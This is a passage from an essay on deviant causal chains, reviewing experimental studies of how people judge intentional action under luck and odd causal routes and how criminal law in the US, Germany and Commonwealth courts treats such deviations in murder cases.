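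There are at least four possible explanations for why people might deny that the gunman in the stampede case killed intentionally. They might deny it because the death didn't come about as he planned, because a wild shot was very unlikely to kill, because he lacked the skill or knowledge to kill in that way, or because they think his desire for the death was only a weak cause of it. An experiment to separate these explanations has to change one feature while holding the others fixed, which is hard to do.

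### Increasingly strange routes

In 2003 the psychologists David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom published four studies of how people react to agents who intended an outcome and caused it. Participants gave less blame for bad outcomes and less praise for good ones when the intention, the cause and the outcome were connected in an unusual way. The fourth study indicated that this came from gut feelings about right and wrong rather than deliberation. So people who blame the gunman less because of the pigs may not be applying a principle they could state. But these studies were about blame and praise, and someone could blame the gunman less while still thinking he killed intentionally.

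In 2010, Paulo Sousa and Colin Holbrook asked participants directly about intentional action. One of their stories had two versions. In the first, John wants to win a rifle contest but has never fired a gun. His hand slips and the shot goes wild, but the bullet bounces off a rock into the bull's-eye. In the second, he aims at his aunt's heart because he wants to inherit her money, and the bullet bounces off the rock into her heart. Most participants said that John didn't hit the bull's-eye intentionally, but the great majority said that he hit his aunt's heart intentionally.

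Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, explain this by arguing that "intentionally" has two meanings. On the composite concept, an agent does something intentionally only if he intended it and it came about as he planned. On the naïve concept, he need only intend to do it and do it. They think blame depends mostly on what the agent was trying to do, so a murder brings the naïve concept to mind. They think credit for winning a contest depends partly on how the person won, so more people think of the composite concept when they judge a win.

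Their 2015 experiment tested how strange a route could become before this difference disappeared. They analysed the answers of 306 American volunteers, recruited online, who each read one of ten stories (about 30 people per story). In half the stories, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by shooting a vase the neighbour inherited from his grandmother. In the other half, Fred has to break a vase to win a game. Neither man is skilled with a rifle, and both shoot off target. In the mildest version, the bullet bounces off a rock and hits the vase. In the next, it bounces off the rock into the tyre of a passing car. The car hits a post, which falls onto a tree and breaks off a branch, and the branch lands on the vase. Later versions add a rolling log, a mousetrap, a squirrel and a dog. In the most extreme version, a boy chases the squirrel, loses sight of it, and throws the vase after it in frustration.

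Participants rated how much blame or credit the man deserved, whether it sounded right to say that he broke the vase, and whether it sounded right to say that he broke it intentionally. All three ratings fell as the route grew stranger, though blame and credit fell least. Sam's ratings were significantly higher than Fred's for the first four routes. For the fifth, only the difference in blame or credit was still statistically significant.

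Sousa and colleagues conclude that the difference in intentionality ratings persists at every level of deviance except the fifth, the most extreme, but the evidence that it disappears there is weak. On a scale from 0 to 6, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference at that level ran from 2.09 points higher for Sam to 0.36 points higher for Fred, so a large difference may have remained. In the overall analysis, the difference between the two men did not change significantly with how deviant the causal route was. The fifth route also introduces another person, a boy, and several participants explained their low ratings by saying that he had broken the vase.

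The study shows more clearly that strange routes to an outcome make people less willing to call it intentional, even when the agent is malicious. But each added step also makes success less likely, so we can't tell from the ratings whether strangeness or low probability matters more. Participants mention both in their explanations. One said of Fred, "He didn't mean to break the vase with a ricochet", which is very close to the protest Keil expects from the gunman. Another called the means "totally random and accidental".

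### Luck, skill and knowledge

To study luck without deviance, researchers need stories in which the agent succeeds in the way he planned, even though success was unlikely. In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked undergraduates to write down what it means to do something intentionally. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) lists five elements in the answers: desire, belief, intention, awareness of what one is doing, and skill, which is the only one that would exclude a lucky shot.

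Knobe tested judgments of intentional action in 2003 with stories about Jake, who is either an expert marksman or a poor one whose hand slips. He shoots at a bull's-eye to win a contest or at his aunt for her money, and he always hits. People were less likely to say that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally when he was unskilled, but skill made much less difference when he killed his aunt. Steve Guglielmo and Malle pointed out in 2010 that a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye, so the stories differ in difficulty as well as morality.

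The unskilled shot isn't a pure case of luck either. Sousa and colleagues report that when they used similar stories without a rock, most participants who denied that the hit was intentional explained that the shot hadn't gone as planned. One said that Jake hadn't meant to fire at that moment. Jake loses control of the gun, unlike the poor marksman, who aims, fires and hits the target despite odds of a hundred to one.

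Falkenstien, who replicated Knobe's result in 2013, suggested that the murder makes readers wonder why Jake did it, while the contest makes them wonder how he succeeded. Only the first question draws attention to his intention. But when she prompted participants to think about one question or the other, only their judgments about the contest changed. Sousa and colleagues take this to support their view that both concepts affect judgments about the contest, while only the naïve concept matters to most people when they judge the murder.

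In a 2005 story by Thomas Nadelhoffer, a man prevents a nuclear explosion by guessing a ten-digit computer password. Participants said that he prevented the explosion intentionally, although he was far less likely to guess correctly than the woman who opened the combination lock with 4071. This suggests that people sometimes call a success intentional even when it was very unlikely. But they might judge entering the correct password differently from preventing the explosion.

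Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* describes several experiments that Samantha Ericson and colleagues published in 2023. Two children each want a pink gumball and get one from a machine that dispenses gumballs at random. People are more likely to say that a child got it intentionally if her machine contained mostly pink gumballs. They are also more likely to say so if she could have used a machine with mostly grey ones instead. These findings count against the idea that skill explains the whole effect, because getting a pink gumball from a random machine involves no skill.

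The actual odds seem to matter more than what the agent believes about them. In another of Ericson's experiments, a girl believes that a machine contains mostly yummy gumballs when it contains mostly yucky ones. She happens to get a yummy one, and most participants denied that she got it intentionally. In a 2007 story by Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman, an excellent bowler named Earl makes the opposite mistake. He thinks that the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down, but they are ordinary wooden pins and he knocks them down easily. Most people said that he did so intentionally.

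But a high chance of success isn't always enough for people to call an action intentional. Carlotta Pavese and Paul Henne (2023) described a game show contestant who presses a button that is supposed to open one of ten doors at random. She wins a car if door three opens. Unknown to her, someone has fixed the button so that door three always opens. Participants denied that she opened it intentionally, although the button was certain to open it. She resembles the gunman in the valley full of nervous pigs, whose shot will almost certainly kill for a reason he doesn't know about.

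Pavese and Henne argue that such judgments depend on whether people think the agent knows how to do what she did. Earl knows how to knock down pins, even if he doubts that he can do it this time, but the contestant doesn't know how to open door three. In another 2023 paper, Pavese, Henne and Bob Beddor found that people are less willing to say that someone knows how to do something, or that she does it intentionally, if she has the right belief about how to do it only by chance. Mele's exam candidate Fred is in roughly this position, since he fills in the right answer only because his pencil slipped earlier.

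### Whether blame comes first

The moral differences complicate explanations that appeal to plans, odds or skill, but they are central to the explanation given by the psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher David Rose. On Alicke's culpable control model, people react to a person's character, motives and deeds with an immediate wish to blame or excuse him. They then interpret ambiguous evidence about what he caused, foresaw and intended in a way that justifies this reaction. Deviant chains are a good test of the model because they leave a lot of room for interpretation.

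Rogers, Alicke and colleagues (2019), in *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, ran three experiments with American undergraduates. They use "deviant" broadly, to cover lucky successes and actions under duress as well as odd causal routes. In the first experiment, 93 students read about Melissa, who hears an intruder and fires at a window to scare him. The bullet bounces off a beam and barely misses the man, who is her neighbour. Half the students read that Melissa was quarrelsome and unpleasant, and half read that the neighbour was. On an 11-point scale, students rated Melissa's intent to injure him at 4.69 on average when she was the unpleasant one and 3.20 when he was. They also thought the unpleasant Melissa had come closer to killing him, although the bullet took the same path in both versions.

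The second experiment is more relevant to accidental success. Another Melissa, who has never fired a gun, sees her husband in the distance, fires from a car without aiming, and hits him in the heart. In one version she had abused him, and in the other he had abused her. The 234 students judged the killing more intentional when Melissa was the abuser than when she was the victim (7.69 versus 6.31 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also rated her as having thought it more likely that she would kill him. This is good evidence that an agent's character affects such judgments, especially since ratings of how much she wanted to kill him didn't differ significantly between the versions. But the rating was above the midpoint even when she was the victim, so most of the willingness to call this very lucky shot intentional didn't depend on how likeable she was.

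In the third experiment, 299 students read about a hijacker with a gun who orders a pilot to fly to Cuba, and rated how far they agreed that the pilot flew there intentionally. The average was 6.70 out of 10 when the pilot was already planning to divert the plane to see his mistress, 5.30 when he was merely delighted by the chance to see her, and 3.91 when the story didn't mention his wishes. Rogers and colleagues interpret this as another effect of blame. But a pilot who was going to Cuba anyway may be flying there for his own reasons as well as the hijacker's, and people could reasonably take that into account.

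The ordinary pilot's rating was low even though he knows exactly what he is doing. This gives some support to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's claim that someone with a gun to his head may not intend what he does, at least as a claim about ordinary usage. But the students may have taken "intentionally" to mean "willingly".

For each experiment, Rogers and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which blame affects judgments of foresight, likelihood or causation, and these in turn affect judgments of intention. The data fit the model, but this doesn't show that blame came first. A student might have blamed Melissa more because they thought the killing was more intentional. In the vase experiment, blame and credit also accounted statistically for the difference between Sam and Fred. But Sousa and colleagues interpret this as people choosing a suitable meaning of the word, not as bias.

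Replication results are mixed. FORRT's *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat a 2011 study by Alicke, Rose and Dori Bloom, which failed. That study was about judgments of causation, so the failure bears only indirectly on judgments of intention. FORRT's *Bad acts, blameworthy agents, and intentional actions* records one attempt to repeat a 2006 study by Nadelhoffer on blame and intentional action, which succeeded. The atlas credits both attempts to a 2018 project led by Florian Cova. The connection between moral judgments and judgments of intentional action therefore seems better supported than Alicke's explanation of it.

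Adding a bad outcome to a bad intention doesn't always increase the punishment people assign. In *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited*, Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath describe an effect that Cushman reported in 2008. People assign less punishment for a failed attempt to do harm if the intended harm happens anyway, through an independent chain of causes, than if it doesn't happen at all. This would be surprising if the wish to blame someone for a bad outcome made people overlook how it came about. Apparently people care whether the attempt caused the harm, even when both are present.

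### Wanting as a cause

Quillien and German propose a simpler explanation that covers much of this evidence. On their view, people think an agent did something intentionally to the extent that what she did depended causally on how much she wanted it to happen or not to happen. Their account doesn't require the agent to have any skill or to believe that the action will succeed.

Their full definition requires that the agent's attitude caused the outcome, and did so in the way people typically expect attitudes to cause things. People normally expect an agent's beliefs and attitudes to lead to a decision, and the decision to lead to an action. In Quillien and German's example, a king's advisers read his wishes with a brain sensor, discover that he would approve of a new bridge, and build it without asking him. His wish caused the bridge to exist, but not through any decision of his, so he didn't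 build it intentionally.

The definition refers to attitudes and not just desires because people often count unwanted side effects as intentional. In a well-known 2003 experiment, Knobe described the head of a company who approves a policy knowing that it will harm the environment, though he doesn't care about the environment either way. People say that he harmed it intentionally. If the policy will help the environment instead, they say that he didn't help it intentionally. The definition can explain the first answer because the harm depended on his indifference. If he had cared enough about avoiding it, he would have rejected the policy. The second answer is harder to explain because he could also have rejected the policy if he had strongly wanted not to help.

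People treat causation as a matter of degree. When lightning starts a forest fire, people regard the lightning as much more of a cause than the oxygen, even though the fire needed both. According to a popular psychological theory, people judge a cause by imagining other ways events might have gone. They ask whether the outcome would have happened without the cause (necessity) and whether the cause would still have produced the outcome in slightly different circumstances (robustness). People also tend to see something as more of a cause when it violates a moral norm. This could explain why an executive's indifference to doing harm seems to be a stronger cause than his indifference to helping.

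We can see how robustness works by imagining a hundred versions of a rifle contest. In fifty of them a marksman wants to hit the bull's-eye, and in the other fifty he doesn't care and never hits it. Suppose an expert hits it in 45 of the first fifty, and a novice in only one. Necessity doesn't distinguish them, because neither ever hits the bull's-eye without wanting to. But the correlation between wanting to hit it and hitting it is about 0.90 for the expert and only 0.10 for the novice. If people's causal judgments follow something like this correlation, they will say that the expert hit the bull's-eye because he wanted to, but hesitate to say the same of the novice.

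Quillien and German tested their definition in six studies. They found that judgments of causation and intentional action were similar in everyday cases, and that causal judgments showed the same difference between harmful and helpful side effects. They also tested a deviant case in which, by most philosophical accounts, a desire causes the outcome. People rated causation almost as low as intentional action. In another study, the definition implied that the two kinds of judgment would differ, as in the story of the king, and they did.

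The result about deviance could mean either that the ordinary concept of causation already excludes deviant chains or that people don't hear "because he wanted to" as a claim about causation alone. When we say that a child spilled her milk because she wanted to, we usually mean that she did it on purpose. On the second reading, participants would be reluctant to say that the climber's grip loosened because he wanted it to, even if they knew that his desire had made him nervous. We would then learn little from the finding about what makes a causal chain deviant.

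### Comparing the explanations

Quillien later ran three experiments with American adults to compare this account of luck with the two leading alternatives. One is that people look at whether the agent knew how to get the outcome, and the other is that they look at how much her action raised its probability. In each experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the outcome was intentional, whether it happened because the agent wanted it, whether she knew how to bring it about, and whether her action had raised its probability.

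The first experiment used Knobe's stories about Jake. Quillien analysed answers from 198 participants, who each read all four versions. On average, they rated the skilled shots 6.65 for intentionality and the unskilled ones 5.19. Skill made more difference in the contest than in the murder, as Knobe had found. Causal ratings followed the same pattern, averaging 6.56 for the skilled shots and 5.35 for the unskilled ones. Ratings for knowing how and for raising the probability also followed this pattern.

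These averages also show that people were far from rejecting the lucky hit outright. Since no rating could exceed 7, they imply that the novice's bull's-eye averaged between about 3.7 and 4.4, close to the neutral midpoint of 4, and that the novice who killed his aunt averaged at least 6. People seem to have been undecided or divided about the contest, which supports the view that there is no precise threshold for how much skill is enough.

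The second experiment concerned a puzzle that Eric Kraemer raised in 1978. In one story, Joan wants to kill Bill, who is at the end of one of ten paths. She pulls a lever that shoots an arrow down a path at random, and the arrow goes down path eight, where Bill is standing. In the other story, Sally pushes a button on a game show. A machine draws a ball at random from a container of mostly purple balls, and she wins a car because the ball is green. Each of the study's 673 participants judged either the means in one story, such as getting the green ball, or the end, such as winning the car.

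People rated Joan's killing Bill as much more intentional (6.01) than her sending the arrow down path eight (2.62), even though she could do one only by doing the other and both were equally likely. Quillien explains the difference by what would have happened if Joan had wanted something else. If she hadn't wanted to kill Bill, she wouldn't have pulled the lever, and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would still have pulled the lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. The causal ratings, 5.39 for the killing and 2.68 for the path, fit this explanation.

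The same reasoning applies to Sally. If she hadn't wanted a car, she would have had no reason to push the button, but if she had wanted a purple ball, she would still have pushed it. Yet the causal ratings in her case were almost identical, at 2.22 for winning the car and 2.20 for getting the green ball. The intentionality ratings differed slightly, at 2.70 and 2.20. Quillien accepts that something other than causal judgment might explain at least part of the effect. The result for Sally also casts doubt on his explanation of the result for Joan, because that explanation doesn't depend on anyone trying to commit murder. Perhaps people judge Joan by her murderous aim, as blame-based accounts suggest.

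In the third experiment, Liz wants a green gumball. A machine has one container of mostly green gumballs and another of mostly purple ones. She presses the button for the mostly green container, either because she knows what the buttons do or at random. The machine then either works normally or malfunctions and draws from the mostly purple container. She gets a green gumball in every version. Quillien excluded 56 of the 198 participants for failing comprehension questions, which left 142.

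The average intentionality rating was 4.88 when Liz knew what the buttons did and 2.91 when she didn't. It was 4.65 when the machine worked normally and 3.14 when it made the mistake. As Quillien predicted, the mistake lowered ratings more when she knew what the buttons did. If she pressed one at random, her desire for green didn't affect which container she chose, so it made less difference whether the machine worked normally. Causal ratings showed the same pattern, but the ratings for knowing how and raising the probability didn't.

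For each experiment, Quillien calculated how strongly each of the other ratings predicted intentionality ratings, with the remaining two held fixed. Larger numbers in the table mean stronger predictions. The last column gives the share of the experimental effect on intentionality that causal ratings accounted for. This was the effect of skill in the first experiment, of asking about ends instead of means in the second, and of the machine's mistake in the third.

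| Experiment | Participants | Caused by the desire | Knowing how | Raising the probability | Share accounted for by causal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marksmen | 198 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Means and ends | 673 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 45% |
| Gumballs | 142 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 49% |

Causal ratings were the best predictor of intentionality ratings every time. Across the twelve combinations of story and question, average intentionality ratings correlated at 0.98 with average causal ratings, compared with 0.88 for raising the probability and 0.82 for knowing how. In the gumball experiment, causal ratings alone predicted intentionality better than the other two ratings combined. This is good evidence that people's willingness to say "intentionally" closely follows their willingness to say "because she wanted to".

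This is weaker evidence that one judgment produces the other. Quillien acknowledges that the evidence is mostly correlational, and that causal ratings account for only about half of the effect of luck. The two statements may also be so close in meaning that some participants treated them as paraphrases. He argues that a general tendency to give similar answers wouldn't explain why the statements about knowing how and raising the probability were worse predictors. But neither is nearly as close in meaning to "intentionally". A better reply is the earlier finding that people don't always treat causal and intentionality judgments as equivalent.

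Plan matching could also explain the results of the gumball experiment. When the machine draws from the wrong container, Liz's success becomes less likely, but it also comes about in a way she didn't plan. If she pressed a button at random, she had no plan involving a particular container for the mistake to upset. So if judgments depend on plan matching, the mistake should matter more when she knows what the buttons do, as Quillien found. His comparison didn't include a rating of how closely events had followed her plan.

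### What the results mean for the philosophical repairs

The evidence generally favours repairs that depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Bishop's sensitivity condition compares the movements that different intentions would have produced, and the experiments suggest that people make similar comparisons about outcomes. People are more willing to say that a child got her pink gumball intentionally if she could have chosen the mostly grey machine, and so would probably have got a grey one if she had wanted it. Shepherd's idea that control is success across a range of circumstances fits the finding that people give higher ratings when the odds are better.

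Mele and Moser's analysis does less well as a description of usage, because it requires control, and people's judgments respond to the odds even in games where the player has no control. These findings don't show that Shepherd is right about Mike, who is very likely to avoid a double six. Nobody in the experiments judged Mike's case, and higher odds could make people more willing to call a success intentional while still leaving them unwilling overall.

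Joan's case is a direct problem for Shaffer's requirement that someone who brings about an end intentionally must also bring about the necessary means intentionally. People readily say that she killed Bill intentionally but deny that she intentionally made the arrow take the path it did. Earl expects to fail, yet most people still say he knocked down the pins intentionally. His case counts against using Grice's or Bratman's condition on intending to explain why lucky successes aren't intentional.

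Reliability can't be the whole explanation. The contestant with the rigged button is certain to open door three, but people deny that she opens it intentionally. Quillien speculates that people ignore the rigging when they imagine alternatives, because it isn't how the game normally works, whereas wooden pins are normal in bowling. A philosopher who requires a plan or some knowledge could explain the same judgment by saying that the contestant had no idea why her button would work. Researchers could test these explanations by asking people about the gunman in the valley full of pigs, varying whether he knows about the pigs and whether such pigs are normal there.

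None of this explains basic deviance. Quillien considers a man who wants to hit a target so badly that his finger twitches on the trigger before he has aimed seriously. By luck the gun is pointing at the bull's-eye, and he hits it. Quillien suggests people deny that he hit it intentionally because his desire didn't work the way they expect desires to. This condition is the second part of Quillien and German's definition, and it plays roughly the same role as Davidson's "in the right way". Psychologists can find out what people expect, but philosophers also want to know what makes those expectations correct.

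Quillien and German say they aim to describe the ordinary concept of intentional action, not to give a philosophical or scientific definition of it. The two can differ. People once called whales fish, and an accurate survey of that usage would not have shown that whales were fish. Intentional action may depend more on how we talk than whales do, so usage probably deserves more weight here. But usage could still contain mistakes, such as a tendency to judge that a gun was fired more intentionally because its owner was unpleasant.

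Even if nobody is making a mistake, "intentionally" may have more than one meaning, or people may use it partly to express blame. A philosopher would then have to choose which use to explain, and counting people's answers wouldn't settle that choice. For example, if she wants to know whether an agent was in control when he fired, she has good reason to set aside the difference between hitting a bull's-eye and hitting an aunt. If she wants to understand why people protest when he says he didn't mean to do it like that, she may need to explain that difference.

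## Whether an unplanned route should reduce responsibility

A jury could accept that a gunman didn't mean to kill his victim in the way he did and still want to convict him of murder. When someone tries to cause a harm and the harm comes about by an odd route, we have to decide whether he is responsible for the harm or only for the attempt. This matters in practice because most lawyers regard attempted murder as less serious than murder.

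### Too remote or accidental

To be guilty of murder, a defendant must have caused the death, and it isn't enough that the victim would have lived if the defendant had acted differently. Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, gives the classic example of a man who shoots at someone and misses. The victim runs away, and twenty blocks later a piano that movers are hoisting falls on him. He wouldn't have been there if nobody had shot at him, but Robinson says everyone agrees that the shooter is guilty only of attempted murder, because the connection between the shot and the death is too weak.

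Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code covers such cases. The Code has influenced the criminal law of about three-quarters of American states, though most have not adopted this section. If an offence requires the defendant to have caused a result purposely or knowingly, he can still be liable for a result he did not have in mind, provided it involved the same kind of harm as he intended and was not "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a just bearing on his liability or on the gravity of his offence.

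The gunman in the stampede case intended a death and a death occurred, so the harm is of the kind he intended. The jury would have to judge whether the death was too accidental. Robinson considers this wording an improvement on earlier law, which often gave juries either no guidance or complicated rules that conflicted with people's sense of justice. But the wording gives little help to a juror who is unsure about the pigs, since the juror must still decide whether it would be just to let their role affect the gunman's liability.

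Robinson objects that the drafters treated remoteness as a matter of the defendant's state of mind. If a man aims at his victim's heart but hits a lung, he is plainly guilty of murder. Under section 2.03, however, jurors might first have to consider whether a punctured lung is the same kind of harm as a stopped heart. Robinson sees no reason why this difference should matter legally, since murder requires an intention to kill, but not in a particular way. He would therefore make remoteness a second requirement on causation, independent of what the defendant intended.

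This is tidier, but it is hard to judge remoteness without considering the defendant's plan. A second man might fire into the air to stampede the pigs. As in the gunman's case, the shot startles the pigs and they trample the victim, so the causal connection is the same. The second man is surely guilty of murder. Under the Code, the death came about as he intended, so the question of remoteness doesn't arise. Robinson's version has the same result only if the killer's plan can affect whether a death is too accidental.

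### Substantial deviations

German courts explicitly compare what happened with what the defendant imagined. In BGH (2011), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a deviation has no legal significance if it stays within what general experience makes foreseeable and does not call for a different assessment of the deed. The court said that this can be true even when the victim dies of heart failure brought on by stress. In BGH (2017), it held that someone can intend to kill without knowing the details of the physical process that causes death.

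Universität Bielefeld's *(Un-)wesentliche Abweichung von Kausalverlauf* describes an August 2025 decision about a woman who got out of a car in the only direction that let her escape a man trying to kill her. Her escape had become part of the chain of events, but the court again held that the difference between what happened and what he had imagined didn't matter.

*Vorsatz und Kausalabweichung* (Puppe 2008) explains that when a deviation is substantial, the prevailing German doctrine compromises by holding the defendant guilty of an intentional attempt but responsible for the result itself only through negligence. Puppe objects that this doesn't follow from the prevailing theory of intent. The only belief that theory requires of the defendant is that he is creating an unlawful danger. The gunman believed this when he fired, regardless of what the pigs did afterwards.

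The compromise is also odd because it treats the gunman as negligent about the stampede. It is hard to see how he was negligent if nobody could have foreseen it, but if he should have foreseen it, the deviation meets the first condition for having no legal significance. The compromise therefore makes most sense when a deviation was foreseeable but still changes how we assess the deed, and the court's formula doesn't specify when that happens.

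### A victim taken for dead

A plan can also fail and then succeed through the agent's own later acts. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), a Privy Council case, four men plotted to kill a man, took him to a hut and struck him over the head. Believing he was dead, they rolled him over a low cliff and arranged the scene to look like an accident. According to the medical evidence, the blows weren't enough to kill him, and he died of exposure at the foot of the cliff.

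The men argued that this wasn't murder. They intended to kill him when they struck him, but the blows didn't cause his death. Leaving him below the cliff did, but by then they thought they were disposing of a corpse. They said they were guilty at most of culpable homicide, a lesser offence.

The Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from British colonies, upheld the murder convictions. The judges thought it impossible to divide up "what was really one transaction". The men had done everything as part of a single plan, and it would be "much too refined" to acquit them of murder because they thought they had achieved their purpose before they had.

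Later courts have stated the principle differently. The Fiji Court of Appeal (1968) applied it to three men who attacked someone and threw his apparently dead body into a creek. The court held that the men could be guilty of murder even if they threw him in on the spur of the moment, as long as the attack and the disposal formed one indivisible course of conduct. Lesotho's High Court (LesothoLII, 1980) described Thabo Meli as a case in which no new act had intervened to break the causal chain.

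The Privy Council's conclusion seems right, though calling the events one transaction does little to explain it. A better explanation is that the attackers' own acts alone caused the death. The victim lay helpless below the cliff because they had knocked him unconscious and put him there. They were wrong about when he died. The gunman, by contrast, did nothing to the pigs on purpose, and his victim would have lived if the pigs hadn't been there.

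Freie Universität Berlin's *dolus generalis*, a teaching handout on "general intent", covers a similar German case. A woman stuffs sand into another woman's mouth, takes her for dead, and kills her by sinking the supposed corpse. On one view, the deviation falls within ordinary experience, so the attacker is guilty of intentional killing. On another, the events are too unusual, so she is guilty of an attempted killing followed by a negligent one. Lawyers can't settle such a case with the German test unless they agree on what ordinary experience includes.

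### Bernstein's case against the law

Bernstein argues that deviant chains show that the law defines some of its central concepts poorly. In a case she calls Bad Shot, Assassin A shoots at a victim and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, sent by a different agency to kill the same person, and B shoots the victim dead. Bernstein thinks A is guilty only of attempted murder. But A intended the death and acted in order to cause it, and the victim would not have died without his shot. In her view, these are the elements of the completed crime, so the law wrongly classifies him as a murderer.

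Bad Shot is a case of consequential deviance, which Bernstein calls nonbasic. Her main example of basic deviance is Mountaineer, in which a climber plans to drop his partner later but loses his grip too soon. She finds every classification awkward. The climber took no deliberate step towards killing, so even attempted murder seems too strong. Involuntary manslaughter doesn't quite fit, because he intended harm. She tentatively suggests voluntary manslaughter, but admits it may be too severe.

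It does seem too severe. Bernstein herself says that bad intentions alone aren't crimes, and the mountaineer hadn't acted on his when his hand slipped. If he is to blame for the death at all, it is probably for being careless enough to dwell on murder while another man was hanging from his rope.

Bernstein considers several repairs and concludes that none fully succeeds:

- Requiring a foreseeable outcome doesn't help with Bad Shot, because anyone who shoots at a person can foresee that person's death.
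- Requiring a physical process that connects the act to the outcome wouldn't exclude a gunman whose stray bullet dislodges a boulder that crushes his victim.
- Saying that A caused the death but didn't "kill" the victim only restates the verdict.
- Requiring a non-deviant route presupposes an account of deviance that philosophers haven't agreed on. It could also acquit the wrong people. If Jane shoots at Jacintha and the bullet bounces off a slab of marble and kills her, Jane is arguably still guilty of murder.

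There is also a problem of evidence, since any killer could claim that he hadn't meant it to happen that way.

Bernstein's cases are useful, but she underestimates what the law already offers. She treats the phrase "too remote or accidental" as a suggestion from the philosopher Douglas Husak, although it comes from the Model Penal Code. She also says that foreseeability limits liability only in tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, and mostly in negligence cases. But the falling piano case shows that criminal lawyers already require more than proof that the victim would otherwise have lived.

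Some states have a rule that fits Bad Shot. New Jersey's version of section 2.03, reproduced in Justia's *Causal relationship between conduct and result*, also excludes results that are too "dependent on another's volitional act". According to the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-215*, Hawaii separates other people's voluntary acts from natural events for greater clarity. Unlike a pig or a slab of marble, Assassin B chose to shoot. A's best defence is therefore that B did the killing, and A can argue this without mentioning his plan.

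Applying this rule also requires judgment. Bernstein describes a standoff between two gangs in which a man shoots at the rival leader, Jelena, and misses. One of her own men fires back, misses him and kills her. Bernstein thinks the first shooter isn't culpable for Jelena's death. This verdict is less obvious than the one on Bad Shot, because someone who starts a gunfight can expect people to return fire.

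Bernstein wants more precise rules because they would resolve cases faster and leave less room for bias. Experiments in which people judged unpleasant agents more harshly give some support to the second reason. But her own examples suggest that the rules can't be made precise. Maya plans to poison Tegan at ten o'clock as storm clouds roll in, but arrives 45 minutes late and pushes her off a balcony under a clear sky. Nobody needs an exact measure of how far this departs from the plan, which is impossible to give, because Maya still deliberately killed Tegan, by a new method.

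### The same will

Courts can decide these cases without settling what the defendants deserve. Suppose three gunmen fire with the same intention and beliefs. The first shoots his victim dead, the second misses but stampedes wild pigs that trample his victim to death, and the third misses and harms no one. If people deserve blame only for what they willed, all three deserve the same blame, and the unplanned route to the death does not reduce the second man's.

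Luck can make a large difference to punishment even when nobody intends any harm. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar, drive off drunk, and lose control of their cars on the snow. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Treating two equally reckless drivers so differently seems wrong, but so does fining Peter $250 for killing a child.

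The argument from the will is a good reason to think the second gunman as wicked as the first, but a poor reason to hold him responsible for the death, because the third gunman had the same will and nobody died. Someone who accepts the argument could conclude that the law should ignore results altogether, and Robinson notes that some scholars think resulting harm shouldn't count. But anyone who thinks the first gunman is responsible for more than the third already believes that events after the shot can affect responsibility, so they need a separate reason to say that the route to the death can't affect it.

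One possible reason to hold the second gunman responsible is that he got exactly the result he wanted, which leaves him little ground to object. But the man whose victim died under the piano also got the result he wanted, and hardly anyone would convict him of murder.

### Control over the danger

The opposing view is that a person is responsible for an outcome only if it expresses his control. The first gunman's aim explains why his victim died, while the second gunman had already missed when the pigs bolted. So on this view the second is responsible for attempting murder but not for the death.

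As it stands, this requirement is too strict. A marksman with one chance in a hundred of hitting his victim has little control over whether he succeeds, but if he hits and kills, being a bad shot would be a perverse reason to convict him only of an attempt. Peter had no control over his car when it hit the girl, but he is still responsible for her death.

Responsibility more plausibly requires control over the danger that led to the outcome. Peter could have chosen not to drive, and hitting someone is one of the main dangers of driving drunk. The poor marksman chose to expose his victim to a bullet, and a bullet killed the victim. But a man twenty blocks from a shooting is in no more danger from falling pianos than anyone else in the street, so if one kills him, his death doesn't result from the danger the shooter created. This also explains why a killer should normally still be convicted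 of murder if the bullet ricocheted.

On this view, the gunman's responsibility depends on what he knew or should have known about the pigs. If everyone in the valley knows that shots make the pigs stampede, trampling is one of the dangers of firing there, and he is responsible for the death. If the pigs are hidden and nobody could have expected them, he is responsible only for the attempt, though he is just as wicked.

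Two negligence cases that Bernstein discusses show that how we describe the danger still matters. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a train driver who had been driving much too fast shut off his engine and jumped before a collision. The crash didn't immediately injure Bunting, but it restarted the engine, which then struck him, and he recovered damages. In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, an oil company negligently started a fire. A woman fleeing from her bakery across the street tripped over a chair and had a miscarriage, and the court ruled against her. Described broadly, both dangers were obvious, since a speeding train might hit someone and a person fleeing a fire might fall. But nobody would have predicted the details, such as a driverless engine starting up again or that particular chair. The courts seem to have described the danger broadly in the first case and narrowly in the second.

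### Wrongness and punishment

Cushman tested whether people separate what an agent had in mind from what she caused. In his first two experiments, volunteers read stories that differed in whether the agent wanted to cause harm, whether she believed she would, and whether the harm occurred. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal held by her partner, who either gets burned or lets go in time. Four groups of 160 people each answered a different question. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained.

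| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether harm occurred explained about seven times as much of the variation in judgements of blame and punishment as in judgements of wrongness. In a third experiment, harm always occurred, but sometimes it had a separate cause, as when Jenny's partner let go and then picked up a different piece of hot metal. Whether the agent caused the harm explained 56 per cent of the variation in judgements of blame, 36 per cent for punishment and only 6 per cent for wrongness.

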